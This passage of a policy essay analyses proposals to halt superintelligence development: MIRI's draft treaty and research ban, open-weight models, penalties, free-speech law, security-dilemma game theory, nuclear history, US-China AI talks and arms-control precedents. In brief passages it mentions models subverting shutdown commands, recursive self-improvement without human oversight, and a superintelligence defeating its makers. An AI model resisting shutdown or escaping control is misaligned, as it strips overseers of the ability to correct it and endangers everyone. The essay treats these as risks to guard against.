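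The curve does not show that methods are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and the curve does not separate the two causes. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then combined two years of accumulated research with several larger runs. If so, part of the acceleration comes from applying that accumulated research at once, and may not last.

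The measurements also have problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units, which may have distorted the comparison. The broader capability indices do not show the same break. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

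OpenAI's pre-training has very likely sped up, but nobody outside the company can tell from the loss curve whether the compute needed for a given ability is falling faster. How long a chip limit would remain effective depends on how fast that compute requirement falls. A government would still be unwise to plan on threefold progress, because that figure omits post-training and most of the newer estimates are higher.

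### Making research illegal

To slow improvement in methods, the *Tentative Draft* restricts work on better training methods, training across scattered or consumer machines, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which nobody could fund, host, teach or publish.

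Each government would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise violations, and receive confidential reports from people who had accidentally discovered a forbidden improvement. International staff might interview former AI researchers, keep track of their jobs and whereabouts, and work as auditors inside organisations that seemed risky.

These measures are meant to address sudden advances as well as steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress in one step. Another such discovery might come with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that the limit on hardware would have little effect.

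A research ban is more plausible than it first appears, even though it would be hard to police a mathematician working with a notebook. Scher and colleagues argue that few people have the relevant skills, probably only thousands or tens of thousands. New methods also have to be tested. If the most valuable ones show their advantage only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, the cap on training would make them hard to find or confirm. The ban would still not stop someone from finding methods that work well on small clusters.

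The draft's definition of restricted methods also has a gap. It excludes methods that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as prompting, so researchers could apparently keep looking for better ways to make an existing model reason for longer or divide a task among many copies.

### When existing models can do AI research

MIRI's plan would regulate training much more tightly than the use of finished models. Scher and colleagues concede that this would no longer be enough if merely running a model could cause a catastrophe, or if a model could substantially automate AI development. Governments would then have to control inference too, which Scher and colleagues expect to require "more invasive measures".

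The research ban depends on the scarcity of skilled people, and a model with the same skills would remove that scarcity. Its owner could run many copies at once, and an agency could not track them by following careers, as it could with human researchers. An inspector at a monitored data centre might confirm that every chip was running an old, lawful model and still miss that the model was designing a better way to train its successor. To catch this, somebody would have to examine users' requests and the models' answers. Companies could block requests for AI research and keep records for officials, but those records would also contain medical questions, business plans and private conversations.

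Research by AI might also make the chip limit obsolete much sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, software improvements alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even if the amount of hardware never grew. Experiments would still take time and chips, but more efficient methods would reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

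The findings on scale count somewhat against this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure progress over a few months rather than against methods a decade old. But Davidson is discussing companies that can use their large data centres freely. A cap on training would deny researchers, human or AI, the large experiments they need.

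Existing models may be close to the point at which MIRI's framework needs controls on inference. The sponsors of the American bill already believe that today's models can greatly accelerate AI research. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Scher and colleagues describe their plan as likely to be sufficient "if implemented soon".

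The American and British bills deal with the problem more directly than MIRI's draft by restricting models that can do AI research. These rules would spare governments from reading everybody's conversations, but only if developers could remove the ability to do AI research from models already in use or withdraw those models.

### Models that people have already copied

Removing capabilities from a model, or withdrawing the model, is at least feasible if it runs only in its developer's data centres. The capabilities that Sanders and Casar want removed include subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Officials could test the altered model and check that the company had stopped running the old one.

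They could not do the same for an open-weight model, because everyone who downloaded the original would still have it.

Published weights also weaken the chip limit, because they preserve the results of earlier computation. Training DeepSeek-R1 from scratch would take 16 H100s sixteen years at half speed. Anyone with the weights can skip that training and start improving the model. The same 16 chips would pass the threshold for reporting a training run in about two weeks and reach the cap on post-training in about five months.

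Running an open-weight model takes even less equipment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has about 120 billion weights. Stored at half a byte each, they take up about 60 gigabytes, so they fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100.

Governments could order websites to remove the weights and companies to stop offering the models. That would end most casual use and make copies harder to find. Removing the remaining copies would mean searching private computers. On Schlangen's reading, the American bill bans possession of any system with one of its precursor traits, so a student with an old model on a hard drive might be committing a crime.

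Models already in circulation may not be capable enough to do serious AI research, and that is the main protection against them. Each stronger open release permanently weakens this protection, so even a government that is undecided about a wider ban has a good reason to restrict new releases early.

### Punishing violators

The American bill sets the heaviest penalties in these proposals. According to the sponsors' summary, a person who violates or tries to circumvent the bans and pauses could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which the government-technology news site MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

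MIRI would let each government set its own criminal sentences, provided they are proportionate and severe enough to deter. The notes to the *Tentative Draft* suggest that countries might also explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

Dissolving a company would strongly deter its investors, but its engineers would keep their knowledge and its model weights would still exist. A court would therefore also need the power to order the weights destroyed, as ControlAI's draft provides. The offence would also need a clear definition. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and a developer facing 20 years in prison would have a strong reason to argue that "superintelligence" is too vague.

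### Policing and the concentration of power

A ban that lasted decades might require a great deal of policing. Officials would track chips, inspect training runs and monitor researchers, and as AI methods improved, they would have to police ever smaller computers. Critics fear this would lead to something like a worldwide police state.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse a central register of chips or a programme for tracking researchers. They reply that unchecked development is much more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Scher and colleagues would limit the state's new powers by defining them narrowly, making their use transparent and placing them under multilateral control. They also note that the US government already conducts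 extensive surveillance, controls exports and inspects nuclear facilities.

This reply is persuasive against an unregulated race, but weaker against the alternatives that most governments are considering. A government could require outside tests and block dangerous training runs without banning research or monitoring former researchers. The reply also assumes a superintelligence that obeys its owners, and MIRI thinks developers are not on course to build one. If the superintelligence disobeyed, its owners would lose control along with everybody else. MIRI's case for intrusive policing therefore depends mainly on the risk of extinction, and the argument about tyranny alone will probably not convince people who consider that risk small.

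The amount of policing needed would also depend on how people responded to the ban. If large training runs were illegal, investors would put their money elsewhere and most students would choose another field. Methods would then improve more slowly than they do today, when companies spend vast sums on them. A ban that began early and was widely accepted might therefore need little more policing than other dangerous industries do. This would not hold if the ban began after AI could do the research.

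### Free speech and the nuclear precedent

The research ban would face its most serious legal obstacle in the United States, where the Constitution's First Amendment protects freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do. Papers and lectures about training methods have at least as strong a claim to protection. Joining a treaty would not remove the obstacle, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

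The closest American precedent is the law on nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts information about designing nuclear weapons from the moment it is created, a doctrine known as "born secret". The government has applied it even to private citizens working from public sources. In 1979 it sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, and a federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case as moot after similar information appeared elsewhere. The *Tentative Draft* points out that the Supreme Court therefore lost a chance to decide whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment.

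American officials have also restricted other kinds of knowledge. The *Tentative Draft* reports hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. These cases show that the government can suppress technical knowledge for years, but not that a court would uphold a ban on AI research.

Keeping nuclear knowledge secret was in some ways easier than banning AI research would be. Much of that knowledge began in government laboratories, whereas companies and universities around the world have published AI methods for decades. The US government also kept nuclear secrets so that it could use them, and in 1954 Congress amended the law to give private companies access to some of them for civilian power. A ban on AI research would deny new methods to everyone, including the government.

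Secrecy would also have to work better for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Someone who learns how to design a nuclear weapon still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to obtain, whereas someone who learns a much better training method might need only a few chips.

Limits on chips and training runs regulate what people do with machines, so American courts would probably be more willing to uphold them than restrictions on research. But these limits will not last if research continues. The rest of MIRI's plan therefore depends on the research restrictions, which are its most vulnerable part under free-speech law.

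### The benefits that people would forgo

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would mean giving up useful AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would limit the loss by keeping current models available and exempting specialised systems, and they hope the research ban would do very little damage outside AI.

That hope seems too optimistic. Chips that train AI also render films, run scientific simulations and help forecast the weather, so restrictions on designing and manufacturing better ones would hold back those uses too. A hospital could keep today's diagnostic model, and a laboratory might get an exemption to train a specialised successor, but neither would benefit from general improvements that nobody had thought to request. Over a halt of several decades, some patients would probably die of diseases that better AI could have helped cure. MIRI accepts this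 loss because it believes the alternative is likely to kill everyone.

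## Why governments build what they fear a rival will build

A government that banned advanced AI at home would give up the technology's benefits immediately, but how much safer it became would depend on what other governments did. Political scientists studied this problem long before AI became a concern, mostly in the context of navies and nuclear weapons. Their work helps explain how two governments can both build a weapon that each would prefer never existed.

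### The security dilemma

The standard account is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. The dilemma is that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe.

A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but a country can rarely protect itself without threatening others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, British ministers believed it was meant for use against Britain. Jervis thinks they were right about the German fleet but often overlooked how threatening their own looked to Germany.

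The security dilemma can also arise with AI. A government might train a model to find and repair flaws in its own computer networks, and a rival would have good reason to worry, because the model could find flaws in the rival's networks too. According to Jervis, the dilemma is mildest when defending is easier than attacking and when governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. With a general-purpose model they usually can't tell, since the same model can be used for both defense and attack.

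Jervis uses two simple games to show when states can escape the security dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would rather have a share of the stag than anything else. But if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry, so a hunter who doubts the others will take the rabbit first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Trust is enough to solve a Stag Hunt but not a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, because a player who was certain of the other's loyalty would still betray them.

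If the players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other in the next round, and Jervis treats this repeated game much like a Stag Hunt. A race to superintelligence may leave less room for punishment, because there may be no next round if the first country to succeed gains overwhelming power.

In Jervis's view, the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve without a meal today is likely to take the rabbit, even if he largely trusts the others. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but it still has to worry about the rival's next government. Leaders cannot bind their successors, and a halt on AI might have to outlast several governments.

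Officials can also fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered what would follow if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and concluded that Britain should build.

### A worked example

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to build a superintelligence or halt. The numbers here are hypothetical and serve only to show which beliefs matter.

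- A country that succeeds alone gains 10.
- A country that halts while the other succeeds loses 20.
- A catastrophe costs both countries 100, whoever caused it.
- If both build and no catastrophe follows, neither gains an advantage, so the result is worth 0. A shared halt is also worth 0.
- The chance of a catastrophe is 10% with one builder and 15% with two, because there are two projects that could go wrong and both are in a hurry.

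Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives the average result of each choice:

Build alone: 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−100) = −1

Halt while the rival builds: 0.90 × (−20) + 0.10 × (−100) = −28

Both build: 0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × (−100) = −15

| | The rival halts | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | −28 |
| Build | −1 | −15 |

This is a Stag Hunt. Both governments prefer a shared halt to any other outcome, so each would halt if it were sure the other would too. But a government that builds when its rival halts loses only 1 point compared with halting, while one that halts when its rival builds loses 13 points compared with building.

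If *p* is the probability that the rival halts, then halting pays only if:

*p* × 1 ≥ (1 − *p*) × 13

*p* ≥ 13/14, or about 93%

So if two governments were each 90% sure that the other would halt, both would still build. Each would end up with −15 instead of the 0 they could have had by halting, although neither wanted the race. If each were 95% sure, both would halt.

### Beliefs, trust and guarantees

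Changing one assumption at a time produces quite different games.

| | Original example | Risks of 5% and 7.5% | Being left behind costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build alone | −1 | 4.5 | −1 |
| Halt while the rival builds | −28 | −24 | −14.5 |
| Both build | −15 | −7.5 | −15 |
| Best choice | Halt if the rival is at least 93% likely to | Build, whatever the rival does | Halt, whatever the rival does |

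Halving the risk of catastrophe turns the Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both countries would still be better off if they both halted than if they raced, but more trust would not get them to halt. A government with perfect proof that its rival had stopped would build anyway, because building alone is now worth 4.5. Other countries could prevent this only by threatening a penalty larger than that or by persuading the government that the risk was higher than it thought.

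In this example, building alone beats a shared halt when the risk is below one in eleven (about 9%). An official who put the risk at 10% and one who put it at 8% would disagree about whether trust was enough to secure a halt, and they could not determine from any existing experiment which of them was right.

Reducing the harm of being left behind has the opposite effect, making halting the best choice even if the rival builds, though only narrowly (−14.5 against −15). A good guarantee would work this way. Jervis gives an example from Rhodesia in the 1970s, where a proposed scheme would have promised white residents a fair price for their property if they left. The promise could have encouraged them to stay, since nobody would have had to rush to leave before the others.

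A country with an advanced AI project could similarly promise to share the medicines and wealth that came from it, but once it had won the race, nobody could force it to keep the promise. Nuclear weapons might be a better guarantee for the loser, because a country that can retaliate does not have to trust the winner. They would protect it only if a superintelligence could not find and disable them.

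### The bomb that Germany did not build

Physicists in the United States and Britain began pressing for work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, in a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard helped to write, that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, told the British government that the most effective answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. They recommended starting work on the bomb as soon as possible, even if Britain never intended to attack with it.

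A British government committee went further in 1941, arguing in its report that the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no country would want to be without so decisive a weapon. By that reasoning, a government should build the bomb whether or not it knows that a rival is building one.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable but mistaken. German officials concluded by 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they never attempted a programme on the American scale. The Allies learned this mainly by invading. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. The capture of German uranium and scientists the next spring removed any remaining doubt.

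The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, carried on. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left its laboratory at Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had given up on building one, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, Szilard and dozens of colleagues wrote in a petition to President Truman that the danger of a German atomic attack had passed. The petition was dated the day after the United States tested its first bomb. In August, the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

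By then the government had other reasons to finish. It was still fighting Japan, it had spent nearly two billion dollars, and some officials expected the bomb to give them leverage over the Soviet Union. A government might likewise continue an AI project after learning that its rival has stopped. A wartime government is an extreme example, but AI projects also acquire reasons to continue that have nothing to do with a rival, such as pressure from investors who want their money back.

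### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

Four years later, the American government's scientific advisers told it not to build the hydrogen bomb, even though the Soviet Union might build one. The Soviets had tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials expected. Relations were already bad. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the weapons physicist Herbert York recalls the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the fall of Peking to the Communists, all within the previous two years.

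The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an "all-out" effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs. None of the eight members present supported the effort.

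Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally, because it "might become a weapon of genocide". They answered the argument that the Soviets might succeed in building one by saying that an American programme would not deter the Soviets, and that if the Soviets ever used the weapon, retaliating with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective".

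The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi would have made American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that the president invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country could not perfect the bomb without testing it, and others would very probably detect the test. Developing superintelligence would not produce an explosion that rivals could detect.

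In the terms of the worked example, the General Advisory Committee thought the United States would lose closer to 5 than to 20 if it were left behind, while supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought it would lose far more. Jervis uses this debate to illustrate the fear of exploitation, and quotes the supporters' view that if the Soviets got the weapon first, catastrophe would become "all but certain".

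In a memorandum printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the members of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that they could not finally resolve among themselves whether the United States should develop the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the government that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not.

On 31 January 1950, Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb in a meeting that by later accounts lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build one and, when told they could, said the United States had no choice but to proceed. His question did not address the scientists' earlier argument that the United States would be safe without a hydrogen bomb even if the Soviets had one.

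Later events gave the scientists some support. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1952, 33 months after Truman's decision. The Soviets tested a weaker design in August 1953 and a bomb comparable to the American one in November 1955. If Truman had waited for the 1953 test and American scientists had then needed the same 33 months, they would have tested their bomb around May 1956, about six months after the Soviets. During those months the United States would still have had more than two thousand atomic bombs. The May 1956 date is a rough estimate, because the crucial design idea might have come earlier or later than it did.

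The six scientists were probably too hopeful about setting an example. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since at least 1948. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen an American renunciation as a trick or a sign of weakness.

The advice also hurt Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance after a hearing in 1954. A lawyer there asked him whether the majority had opposed only a crash programme. According to the testimony in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he answered that the majority had opposed the programme itself, but insisted that this was never "an unqualified and permanent opposition". Officials who might recommend restraint on AI could reasonably wonder how their advice would look if a rival later pulled ahead.

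### The race to suicide

Many supporters of a ban think comparisons with earlier weapons are misleading. The first country to build a hydrogen bomb gained a weapon, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a country that won the race to superintelligence would have nothing, because everyone in it would be dead. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book, they call AI development "a race to suicide". They point out that North Korea defied international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders do not want to die either.

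The worked example supports them if a government accepts their view of the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 95%, whether one country builds or both do. Building alone is then worth −94.5, halting while the rival builds −96, and building together −95. A country that halts alone is barely worse off than the rival that builds, because catastrophe is almost certain for both. Halting is therefore the better choice if there is even a 1% chance that the rival will halt too, compared with the 93% required in the original example.

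Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a government with a different view of the risk might act differently. They write that some country might be reckless enough to try building AI if it had a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they believe the evidence rules out such odds. The middle column of the table above uses the same 5% risk for a lone builder, and in that case building is the best choice whatever the rival does.

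*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build a superintelligence is a mistake, without estimating how likely people are to lose control of one. It starts from race advocates' own assumptions that the first country to build a superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive.

If that is so, they argue, a rival with nuclear weapons has good reason to attack the leader's data centres before the work is finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike. The leader could avoid this by keeping its project secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. If the rival could steal the results, it would have less reason to attack, but the leader would then gain little by racing.

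Even if the leading country avoided war, it would have built a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces, and so able to defeat its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that a lead would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew very suddenly, which is also when its makers would have the least time to learn to control it. Finally, the few people in charge of an obedient superintelligence could overthrow their own government, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

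Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for a Stag Hunt, and that governments could avoid it with imperfect checks on each other. Their illustrative payoffs give each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. But the threshold is this low because they assume a shared halt is worth five times as much as winning, which an advocate of racing would deny.

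The argument about war is the most original part of the case, because it would apply even to a government that trusted its engineers completely. But there is some historical evidence against it. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet programme, and the Soviets did not attack the American hydrogen bomb programme. Leaders who fear a rival's future weapon may still prefer building their own to starting a war with a country that can strike back.

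A government can also want more capable AI without believing that AI can provide a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. That works only if someone can tell where ordinary progress ends and the race begins, and current definitions do not make that easy.

### When governments disagree about the risk

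Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a rational government would build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they regard Chinese domination as no better than extinction, they will build and accept the 10% risk.

Not everyone would rank those outcomes equally. When physicists considered whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. If a government that shared Compton's priorities counted a catastrophe in the worked example as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, halting would be its best choice whatever the rival did, even at the original risks of 10% and 15%.

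The claim that an AI race is suicidal could persuade a government not to race if the government believed either that the risk of extinction is very high or that extinction is far worse than defeat. It is hard to convince a foreign government of either. Experts disagree about how difficult a superintelligence would be to control. Governments choose which experts to believe, and one that thinks it is close to building a superintelligence has a motive to believe the optimists.

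This disagreement is the best answer to the argument about suicide, though more a practical answer than a logical one. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right about the danger, but a shared halt has to satisfy every government able to build a superintelligence, including the least worried. A government that puts the risk at 5% will not stop because others are more afraid, though it might stop if they threaten it.

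### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has endorsed a halt. In September 2026, after American AI executives called for companies to slow down, Chinese political leaders and commentators close to the government objected, according to SEJ's *China Pushes Back On Calls For An AI Slowdown* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that American warnings about rapid development would only disrupt global governance efforts, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, which summarises a Guardian report.

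President Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026).

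The United States and China nonetheless agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said at the time that the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials thought the talks could also show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable.

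In September Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and set up a regular dialogue on AI, along with a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

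Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what an alert would contain. Trump was also reluctant to add guardrails at the September meeting because he feared losing American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the next round, in November, to cover methods of testing advanced models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), a report on that speech, the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

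Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The account from China's state news agency, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control, with no mention of a military agreement.

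A rule about who orders an attack restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves companies free to develop it. Bessent made the same distinction, telling an interviewer that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. This may have made the agreement easy to reach. Each government can accept it without falling behind, and neither has to trust the other much, since both presumably want their own generals to stay in charge.

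The United States has been trying to slow China down. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved.

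This looks much like Jervis's account of the British navy. American officials describe the chip controls as protection, while the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, has warned them against drawing an "iron curtain" around AI. Xie says China wants the two countries to install "guardrails and brakes" together instead of running an arms race (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026)). But Beijing has not said what the brakes would do, and it has rejected the slowdown American executives proposed.

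The incident channel could still help bring about a future halt. If both governments learned of the same alarming failures, they might come closer to agreeing on the risk, which would help more than general declarations about safety. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Why a freeze suits a leader better than a follower

The research firm Omdia believes that Beijing sees the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to secure an American advantage, according to BriefTea. A freeze could easily have that effect, whatever the executives intended. Under MIRI's ceiling on new training, for example, American companies would keep the strongest models, and Chinese companies would not be allowed to match them.

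The worked example treated a shared halt as equally good for both countries. But a freeze could leave the follower worse off by making its inferior position permanent. Building alone is worth −1, so if the follower loses more than 1 point from the freeze, it would rather build even when it is certain that the leader will halt. A 1-point loss is only a twentieth of the loss from being left behind completely. A leader that gains 2 points by keeping its advantage would need to be 81% sure that the follower will halt before halting itself, down from 93%.

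A follower's attitude should also depend on whether it expects to catch up. If it is sure to lose the race, then joining in brings it the cost of defeat along with a higher risk of catastrophe:

0.85 × (−20) + 0.15 × (−100) = −32

That is worse than the −28 it would get by halting while the leader builds. A follower with no hope of winning therefore has reason to welcome a freeze, but one that expects to catch up has much more to lose from it. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips, but Chinese models trail American ones by much less, and Chinese leaders may well expect the remaining gap to close.

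The leading state may also refuse a freeze if it thinks the risk is small and expects its lead to grow. Trump's statements suggest a view like this. The American government would then be turning down a freeze that favours it over China, in the hope of gaining even more by racing.

Negotiators could try to make a halt more attractive to China by setting the limit somewhat above today's best models, so that Chinese companies could catch up before everyone stopped. They could also offer China a share in the benefits of American systems, or an end to some of the chip controls. Each of these would require the United States to give up part of the lead that Bessent calls its best defence.

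## Weapons that great powers agreed to limit or give up

Great powers have signed dozens of arms control treaties despite these incentives to race, and supporters of a halt hope to add another. Scher and colleagues call the mechanisms in their draft treaty "grounded in historical precedent". Emery-Xu and colleagues looked at much the same history and could not find a clear case in which great powers limited their development of a powerful weapon without having a substitute. If they are right, there are precedents for inspectors and declarations, but not for giving up something that a government thinks it cannot replace.

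### The no-substitute claim

A substitute is another weapon that does the same military job. A government loses little by renouncing one kind of missile if it can still hit the same targets from a submarine.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the pattern arises because great powers cannot rely on others for protection. A small state can forgo a weapon because a stronger ally promises to defend it, but the United States has no stronger ally and will not stake its survival on a coalition of weaker ones. Inspection is also risky because foreign inspectors may learn things that would help an enemy.

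Their appendix lists 42 agreements, from an 1868 declaration against exploding bullets to the nuclear ban treaty of 2017. By their count, 20 have no provision for checking compliance. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that their list contains no precedent for verified limits that would constrain the major powers. But they base this on only three treaties, which cover biological weapons, outer space and missile defence. Their list also includes inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and an "intrusive verification regime" under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. They do not explain why neither counts as a precedent, so these two treaties are the hardest tests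 of their conclusion.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reports that the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof separately concluded that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important influence on whether states will limit it. Crootof adds that states resist banning a weapon that gives them the "only means of accomplishing certain goals". Scharre and Lamberth agree that military value matters most, but think it too simple to say that states ban only useless weapons. They argue that governments weigh a weapon's value against its horror and the fear that an enemy will use it on them.

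| Agreement | Value of the weapon at the time | Possible substitute | How parties could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague gas declaration, 1899 | Unknown | High explosives | No provision | Collapsed in 1915 |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Very high | Smaller battleships, cruisers, aircraft carriers | Spies and newspapers | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Low | Missiles on land and in submarines | Tracking from the ground | Has largely held |
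| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Disputed | The threat of retaliation | Satellites | United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Disputed | Nuclear weapons | No inspections | Soviet Union cheated on a large scale; still in force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | High | Missiles on submarines, ships and aircraft; longer-range missiles | Satellites and inspectors | United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
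| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Moderate | Nuclear weapons and accurate conventional ones | Inspectors | Parties destroyed all declared stocks; some cheated |

### Gas, before anyone knew its value

At a conference in The Hague in 1899, European governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody had properly tested such a shell, so the delegates would be voting without knowing whether gas could be decisive.

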